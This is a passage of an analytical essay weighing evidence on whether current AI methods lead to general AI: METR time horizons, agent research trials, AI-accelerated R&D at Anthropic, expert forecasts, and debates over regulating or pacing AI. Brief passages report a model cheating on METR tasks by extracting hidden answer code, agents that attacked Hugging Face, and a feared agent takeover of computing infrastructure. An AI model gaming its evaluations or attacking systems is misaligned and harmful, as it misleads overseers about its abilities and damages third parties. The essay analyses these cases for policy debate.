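The latest values are also the least reliable. Of the 228 tasks in the January set, only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. It gave a range of roughly 3 to 12 hours for Opus 4.5's horizon. Changing the set of tasks raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 minutes to 214. METR now warns on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, because the models can do nearly all the tasks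 in the set.

Cheating also makes a model's time horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon therefore depends heavily on how many cheating attempts METR detects and how it scores them.

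A model with a 16-hour horizon can't necessarily do two days of any given job. The tasks are nearly all in software, machine learning and computer security, and they come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human times are those of a capable newcomer, and someone who already knew the project would often be much faster. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR extended the method to areas such as self-driving and using a computer. Horizons also grew exponentially in those areas, but from very different levels, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all valuable work.

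Still, longer tasks require additional skills. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new fault, so a model has to keep track of what it has tried and recover from its own mistakes. Those skills would be useful in almost any job, so steady growth in horizons is some evidence for the scaling view, though companies have also trained their models very heavily on this kind of work.

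METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays MIT Technology Review's account of the update. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

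### From test tasks to real work

AI companies have begun to publish how often their AI agents succeed at work done by the companies' own researchers. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied a lot by kind of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

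These rates are well below what METR's horizons might suggest. On the curve above, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete 84% of three-hour tasks. Naam thinks this shows that the famous charts are badly misleading about the real world. He estimates that at 80% reliability, agents can handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which is 33 and 41 times shorter than the benchmark trend implies. Part of the gap comes from how task length is measured, because an expert can be up to ten times faster than the newcomers METR timed. Adjusting for a tenfold difference leaves a factor of three or four. The horizons Naam used for comparison are also extrapolated from a general index of ability, since METR hadn't measured the newest models.

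He adds that progress on real work is much slower than forecast. OpenAI's figures only partly support him. Fitting METR's kind of curve to them gives a 50% horizon that rises from a little under an hour in March to a little over two hours in October, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon barely moves, from about 13 minutes to 16. This calculation is rough because it uses only two points per month and extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data. But it would explain why people looking at the same company disagree, since the agents have become much more likely to succeed at long tasks without becoming much more dependable at short ones.

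Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on whole research projects. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers weren't public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for calling models, extra computing power for experiments and full web access. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

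The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear failures. The authors gave the papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed ideas much like those of the human researchers, but rejected them after trying them on small or artificial datasets. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their credit unspent. They asked AI reviewers for feedback, and in dozens of rounds the reviewers never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

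Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that two papers are a small sample, and that the graders knew an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. A second run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, failed in nearly all the same ways, so the problem probably isn't specific to one model or its software. The standard was high, since NeurIPS also rejects most papers written by people. But a competent researcher with money left and many bad reviews would probably have tried something else.

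Speeding up one part of a job may also add little to the final output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Some of the extra code may never have been meant for release. The rest presumably waits for people to decide what is worth building, check that it works and persuade somebody to use it. The study covers people who use AI tools, so it is weak evidence of what an agent could do alone.

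Agents do worse outside software. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), a Turkish news report, describes GDPx, a test that the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November. It covers 11 fields and imitates real working conditions, so an agent doing a finance task has to find what it needs among thousands of files. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the tasks. Every model scored zero in law. Safety filters lowered some scores in fields such as biology and computer security, but they don't explain the result in law. The firms that wrote the tasks sell training data to AI companies, so they have a reason to pick tasks that current models fail, and they will presumably also sell those companies data to train on for such tasks.

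In all this evidence, models have improved fastest where a program can check the answer, and less in judgement. That pattern is closer to what Mitchell would expect than to even growth across all abilities, but it doesn't prove there is a barrier. Marcus's collection of GPT-2's mistakes also seemed to show a barrier, and OpenAI's agents roughly doubled their success rate on longer tasks in seven months.

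### When models help to build models

Models' ability to help with AI research should be considered separately from their other abilities, because it could change how general AI is developed. If current methods lack something essential, models that speed up research might help people find it sooner.

Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervise that work. Anthropic measured this itself and used its own models for the ratings, so the figures are better evidence that the share rose steeply than that it is exactly 26%.

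METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, with access that outsiders rarely get, and published its report in November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) summarises the findings. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on the company's own index of benchmark scores 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause. People remained in control and used the models mainly as research assistants.

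Luisa Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human help.) She adds that the doubling applies to the kinds of task that are easy to measure. Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning very well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, think that growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

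Anthropic's staff reported being about 12 times as productive with the best internal model as they would be without AI. This came from informal polls and interviews, and people are often poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. But even if they were right, it would be compatible with a mere doubling of overall progress. Suppose AI makes a share $s$ of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The overall speed-up is then

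$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/12}$$

which equals 2 when $s$ is about 55%. Making that 55% of the work instantaneous would raise the speed-up only to 2.2. Further gains would have to come from the other 45%, which probably includes much of the judgement that Kirgis and colleagues' agents lacked, as well as waiting for experiments to finish.

METR saw no major bottleneck that would halt progress in the next 12 months, although it wasn't confident about this. So research on AI may well keep speeding up. That would bring general AI closer if researchers have the right approach, and help them find another if they don't, provided that they or their models can identify which ideas are worth pursuing.

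### Which abilities lag behind

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines general AI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure how far an AI falls short of this, it uses ten human mental abilities drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from decades of intelligence testing. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and a total score of 100 would mean general AI.

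| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These scores stop at GPT-5, which is now more than a year old, and newer models would probably do better at reasoning and vision. But the uneven progress still helps in comparing the two views. Reasoning rose from zero to 7, but much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, a change of method, so it is weaker evidence for scaling than it appears. Long-term memory storage stayed at zero. A language model's parameters normally don't change while people use it, so it can't learn from its mistakes from one day to the next, and making the network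 bigger doesn't change that.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to adding up the scores. With equal weights, a system that can't store new memories can still score 90 out of 100, and he doubts that anyone should call such a system nearly general. Most jobs depend on remembering what happened last week. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing a system with a sample of people on each of ten faculties separately, so that strength in one can't hide weakness in another.

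Developers can work around the missing memory by giving a model a very long prompt, or by having the harness save notes and return them later. Reynolds says this only fakes persistence. That seems a little strict, because people keep diaries, and GPT-6 Astra's much higher ARC-AGI-3 score with OpenAI's own harness suggests that good notes can help a great deal. However, a new employee gets better at the job itself over several months, and notes may not be enough for that. If they are enough, ordinary software will have solved an engineering problem that scaling didn't, which would support the weak scaling hypothesis better than the strong one.

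### What researchers expect

The survey question closest to this dispute comes from a 2025 report by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. The panel asked 475 people, most of them academics, whether scaling up current approaches was likely to produce general AI, and about 76% answered that it was unlikely or very unlikely. People who chose to take part may differ from researchers as a whole. The phrase "current approaches" is also vague, so someone who counted reinforcement learning as a current approach could have answered differently from someone who thought only of bigger text predictors. A researcher could also answer "unlikely" and still expect a new idea to produce general AI soon.

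In late 2023, AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, if science continued without major disruption. When researchers were asked about machines being able to do every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. The two questions seem to describe nearly the same situation, so the 69-year difference is a reason to be cautious about quoting either date alone.

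In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts about a demanding standard for general AI, which required a system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100, and a median date of 2050 if it does. Together these imply very roughly a 40% chance by 2050. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave a median date of 2047 on the same condition.

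People at AI companies tend to expect general AI much sooner. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may later date the creation of general AI to about that time, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. People at these companies know more than most outsiders about unreleased models, but they also have products and shares to sell.

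### Forecasts that missed

AI researchers have been promising too much since the field began, and Mitchell's essay collects several examples. In 1958 the New York Times reported that the US Navy expected an early neural network to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Several car companies promised self-driving cars for 2020. Funding collapsed after some of these disappointments, in periods researchers call AI winters.

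The same essay also shows how quickly cautious assessments can become outdated. In 2021, Mitchell listed conversational companions among the long-promised technologies that had proved much harder to develop than many people expected, and OpenAI released ChatGPT about a year and a half later.

More recent forecasts have often been too slow, including some by people who worry about AI. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast that the best 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, well ahead of that pace. Researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave a 50% date 13 years earlier than those asked the same question a year before. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

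Commentators disagree about whether *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and then advance very rapidly, predicted progress that was too fast or too slow. Naam says that it overestimated the length of real research tasks agents can do by a factor of more than 100. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that Anthropic's speed-up puts reality several months ahead of the scenario. He adds that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, compared with METR's estimate of about 2. Naam considers what an agent can reliably finish alone, while Mowshowitz considers how fast a company's benchmark scores rise when people and agents work together. Both could be right, in which case AI research can speed up a good deal even though the agents doing much of it still need someone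 to tell them when an idea isn't working.

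## Whether concern is justified without a claim of general AI

People who agree about what current models do, and even about when general AI might arrive, can still disagree about what to do now. This is partly because they use "concern" to call for very different amounts of action.

| Request | What has to be true to justify it | Cost if the worry is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Research on the risks | Nobody knows how serious they are | Money and researchers' time |
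| Testing before release | Models sometimes have harmful abilities or tendencies that their developers don't know about | Some delay and expense for each model |
| Legal duties for developers | Companies won't test and report enough voluntarily | Compliance costs, and perhaps fewer competitors |
| A slower pace | Serious harm is fairly likely, and delay would make it less likely | Everyone waits longer for the benefits |

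Few people object to the research. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, is one of the best-known opponents of drastic measures, but in an interview with Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he called mass unemployment and threats to humanity "valid things to worry about" and said he was glad people were studying them.

The case for testing needs a little more evidence, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face provide it because OpenAI had not expected the attack. The case for slowing AI development needs much more. Besides the conditions in the table, rival companies and countries would have to slow down too, or the delay would mostly change who develops the technology first.

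### How far the evidence should move someone

The case for slowing down depends partly on the chance that current methods lead to general AI. Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much broad unprogrammed ability should raise that chance. If $G$ means that current methods lead to general AI, and $A$ means that they produce broad unprogrammed ability, then

$$\frac{P(G \mid A)}{P(\text{not } G \mid A)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not } G)} \times \frac{P(A \mid G)}{P(A \mid \text{not } G)}$$

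Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that two people both start at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. They then learn how many things language models can do.

| | Chance of broad ability if current methods lead to general AI | Chance if they don't | Ratio | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More worried person | 90% | 30% | 3 | 43% |
| Less worried person | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 23% |

The more worried person's odds rise from 0.25 to 0.75, which is a probability of 43% (0.75 divided by 1.75). The other person's odds rise only to 0.30, which is a probability of 23%.

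These two people start from the same view and agree about what the models can do, but they disagree about what to expect from a method that won't lead to general AI. Someone who thinks like Branwen would expect such a method to have stalled long before it could write software, so its success is surprising unless the method leads further. Someone who thinks like Mitchell would expect a system trained on most of what people have written to be good at many things anyway. Most of the dispute over emergence is about how many times more likely the models' success is if the method leads to general AI than if it doesn't. That ratio should be close to one if companies make models broad by training them on one kind of task after another, because this would work either way. It should be higher if models do well on problems unlike anything they were trained on.

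Translation, programming and mathematics come largely from the same models and the same text, so anyone who has already seen two of them should find the third less surprising on either view. Applying a ratio of 3 separately to each would raise 20% to 87%, which overstates the evidence. Failures also count as evidence. If a continuing inability to learn from one day to the next were half as likely on a path that leads to general AI as on one that doesn't, it would lower the probability from 43% to 27%.

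The same numbers show why the size of the request matters. A measure might prevent ten units of harm if current methods lead to general AI, and none if they don't. If its downsides amount to one unit, it is worth adopting when the chance of general AI from current methods is above 10%, so both people should support it. If they amount to three units, the threshold is 30%, and only the more worried person should support it. At six units, the threshold is 60%, and neither should.

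Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think policymakers shouldn't calculate like this at all. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they say a sound probability needs either a record of similar events, as insurers have for car accidents, or a precise model, as poker players have. Neither exists for AI risk, and people's estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They add that nobody knows the policies' costs and benefits either, or sometimes even whether a policy would help or hurt.

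This is a good objection to anyone who presents the 20% as a finding. Two people can still use the calculation to find where they disagree, but a government can't use it to decide what to do.

### Reasons that don't depend on general AI

Someone who thinks general AI is very unlikely could still worry about models whose abilities their developers can't list. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) made this case early. The paper came from Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, was a co-author.

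A model's loss is predictable but its abilities are not, much as the average weather over a season is easier to predict than the weather on a single day. In one family of Google models, the share of generated programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% when the model roughly doubled in size, after much larger increases in size had produced very small gains.

The predictability of loss also encourages companies to invest in larger models. An investor can pay for a much larger model with some confidence that it will be better overall, but nobody can say as confidently which specific abilities it will have. This investment therefore makes unpredictable abilities arrive sooner.

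A model's abilities can also surprise a customer who builds a product with it. The makers of the video game AI Dungeon fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic. The company was unknowingly offering a general language model along with its game.

Schaeffer and colleagues' criticism of scoring rules may explain part of the jump in programming, but it doesn't affect the AI Dungeon example, which doesn't depend on any jump.

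The damage from a missed flaw also depends on how many products share it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani et al., 2021) uses the term "foundation model" for a broadly trained model that others adapt to many purposes, and summarizes the significance of such models as emergence and homogenization. Homogenization means that many products come to depend on the same few models, so a defect in the original passes to everything built on it. While a flaw in one bank's software mostly affects that bank, a flaw in a model that a thousand companies use could appear in all their products on the same day.

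Switching to another company's model may help less than one would hope. *The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it* (2025) notes that most developers now train transformers by much the same method. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found that sharing training data appears to make different systems' outcomes more alike. Somebody who gets a wrong decision from one system may therefore be less likely to get a better one from another.

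Narayanan and Kapoor accept the danger of shared flaws, which they compare to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s because so many computers ran the same software. But they use it to argue against restricting who may build powerful models, because restrictions would leave even more products dependent on even fewer models. This is a problem for people who want strict licensing, because a rule that only the largest companies can afford to follow might make each model safer but a shared failure worse.

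### Acting before the evidence is complete

Governments can rarely wait until they understand a new technology before acting on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which over 100 experts contributed, calls this the "evidence dilemma". According to Government Transformation's *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities*, the report warns that acting too slowly may expose people to harm, but that acting without a sound technical understanding risks badly designed policy. The report doesn't say which risk to take, and the Australian Department of Industry notes that it makes no specific policy recommendations. People who cite it as a call for strict rules are therefore drawing their own conclusion.

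The law firm Wiggin quotes the report as saying that by 2030 progress could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. A policy that makes sense in only one of those cases is therefore risky.

*Radical Optionality* suggests a way round this. It argues, as does the legal research organisation LawAI, that governments should now build the ability to oversee advanced AI so that they have more choices later. The argument assumes a "real possibility" that AI as consequential as the industrial revolution will arrive within ten years, deep uncertainty about what it would be like, and some eventual need for oversight. Someone whose estimate is 23% can accept all of that. Hiring inspectors who understand the technology is useful in most futures, but doing so doesn't justify any particular restriction.

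### How EU law avoids the question

In 2024, the European Union adopted rules that require no decision about general AI. Article 3(63) of its AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition does not mention human-level ability, understanding or how the model acquired its skills.

Article 53 requires providers of such models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on them, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

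Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, these are models with high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters would exceed the threshold at roughly 17 trillion tokens. Computation is only a rough guide to ability, and Article 52 lets a provider argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk.

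Article 55 then requires the provider to evaluate the model, try to provoke bad behaviour from it, assess and reduce systemic risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date of the European Commission's enforcement powers. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a provider to restrict or withdraw it (Articles 91 to 93). Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

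Legislators can turn concern about unpredictable abilities into duties without deciding what counts as general AI, though it is less clear whether those duties work well. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the reporting duty has important limits, and that cases like the Hugging Face attack could go unreported unless regulators read the Act with its purpose in mind. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, so an attack stopped before it causes such harm may not qualify.

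A definition based on generality can also miss dangerous specialized systems, such as a program that helps design pathogens but can't do unrelated tasks. BISI reports that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools in one survey had any safeguards.

### The case for treating AI as normal

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They argue that a better model has little effect until somebody turns it into a product and organisations change how they work. American factory owners got little benefit from electricity for nearly 40 years, until they redesigned their factories around it. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests, where one input was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, but it missed two thirds of cases in practice.

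They also deny that general AI would be a turning point. *AGI is not a milestone*, which they published in 2025, distinguishes what a system can do from the power people give it, and concludes that no threshold of ability would suddenly make control impossible. This conclusion is equally a problem for people who think general AI is the thing to fear and people who say there is nothing to worry about until it arrives.

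Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* in May 2026 to answer the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI has emergent abilities unknown even to its developers, and that this justifies extraordinary regulation. In the essay, they acknowledge that the slow spread of technology is less of a protection against misuse. An attacker doesn't have to redesign a factory or retrain the staff.

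They think a government measure is extraordinary if it acts on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for them, or bypasses the normal process of making law. Each of these features raises the amount of evidence a government should need. Their example is the American government's campaign against encryption. Officials feared that criminals would use it to hide their messages, so they imposed export controls, proposed compulsory back doors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer. The restrictions eventually fell, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

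False alarms do harm, then, and it is easy to overlook because nobody sees the products that a rule prevented. The encryption case is a good reason to be wary of bans and licences, but less of a reason to be wary of testing, which leaves a company free to sell what it has tested.

Narayanan and Kapoor want to make society more resilient rather than restrict models. Governments could help hospitals and schools find weaknesses in their computers, pay people who report software flaws, and improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They doubt that restrictions would gain more than a few months, because freely available models are only that far behind the best ones.

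*AI as Normal Technology* starts from much the same uncertainty about AI's effects as Ganguli and colleagues, but concludes that governments should prepare for damage in general because they can't tell which model will cause it. In a guide to the argument, its authors write that institutions will have to give up "the false comfort of prediction" and respond to unforeseeable effects.

Their second feature doesn't fit the summer's incidents very well, because it assumes that a company makes a tool and somebody else misuses it. In the attack on Hugging Face, there was no malicious customer, and the company that ran the agents was directly responsible. A duty to contain one's own experiments is more like a rule for chemical plants than a ban on encryption. Resilience still helps, because a well-defended target is harder for anyone to break into.

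*AI is not normal technology*, a forum post, replies more generally that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, it doesn't follow that AI will go on behaving like earlier technologies. This is correct, but it doesn't show that AI will behave differently. The post still says that some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, because good defences are more urgent if a technology is abnormal.

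### Harms that already exist

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two of their co-authors on the "stochastic parrots" paper replied that the letter focused on imaginary powerful minds and ignored what companies were already doing. They listed the exploitation of workers, the taking of data without permission, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted rules that made companies open about their systems and accountable for the results.

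They wanted people to stay concerned, but about those whom AI products are harming today. A legislature that spends its session on hypothetical takeovers does have less time for present harms. It is hard to tell how often this happens, because worry about future systems can also produce rules that help with present ones. For example, the EU law that requires developers to look for systemic risks also requires them to publish a summary of training content.

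Their objection is much stronger against forecasts of general AI than against worry about behaviour that developers didn't intend. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice because of unrelated training harms a user now. Opponents of drastic measures also can't easily use Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against ordinary regulation. A legal review in Jotwell notes that the argument doesn't extend to laws on harms such as deepfakes, misinformation and lost jobs.

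### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Its central request is that the US government support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The tools would be used to slow development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

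The open letter that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* asks for a way to slow AI development, without claiming that general AI exists. This request requires less evidence than asking companies to actually slow down. The letter starts from the companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research, and from the difficulty of predicting how much that would speed up progress. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. The title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) identifies the obstacle to slowing down. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but one that does so alone risks losing its customers to the others.

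In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei goes further and gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it helps to build its successors. The second is that the Hugging Face attack showed what a misaligned group of agents might do. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed gives his first reason some support. The damage estimate is a forecast about agents that don't exist yet and deserves the same caution as other forecasts.

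He wants outside evaluators to work inside each company, democratic countries to coordinate their companies, and eventually a wider agreement that includes authoritarian governments. He thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because studying the models of the time to learn about dangerous AI was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models can deceive and attack, so researchers could learn something from them in an extra year or two.

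Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly agreed with him. Governments were less keen, as *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes. President Trump refused to slow down, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to protect American dominance. That accusation has some merit, since The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China so that it can't overtake the United States.

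Others suspected marketing. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic had filed draft papers for a possible share offering. A company in that position may gain from being seen as both powerful and responsible. But we can't tell from its motives whether the agents are dangerous, and letting outsiders check is a sensible response to the suspicion.

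Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier arguments apply here too. If rivals can match the leading models within months, a slowdown that some of them ignore achieves little. Amodei proposes combining coordination with controls on chips, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such controls do little to keep dangerous abilities from spreading. They partly agree with him, however, accepting that evaluating models before release, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare. Their programme of repairs to hospitals and power grids would need that time.

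The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) argues that most companies would hardly notice an unnecessary slowdown. In one survey, 88% of organisations used AI somewhere, but the use of agents was below 10% in almost every business function. Generative AI accounted for only 5.7% of working hours in August 2025. Businesses could spend years learning to use the models they already have.

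Medicine is a harder case. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, each year of needless delay would lead to a great many deaths, and slow adoption in offices would not reduce that number.

Amodei answers some of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He rejects stopping AI development as infeasible and undesirable, and proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators and would limit how fast AI may improve itself. He also argues that the chance of disaster isn't fixed, because it depends on how carefully people build AI. The same point applies to the worked example above. Even someone who knew for certain that current methods lead to general AI wouldn't know from that alone how much harm it would do.

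Mowshowitz, who wants much stronger measures, replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for what companies are trying to build. If he is right, more time will help only if researchers use it to discover new methods of control.
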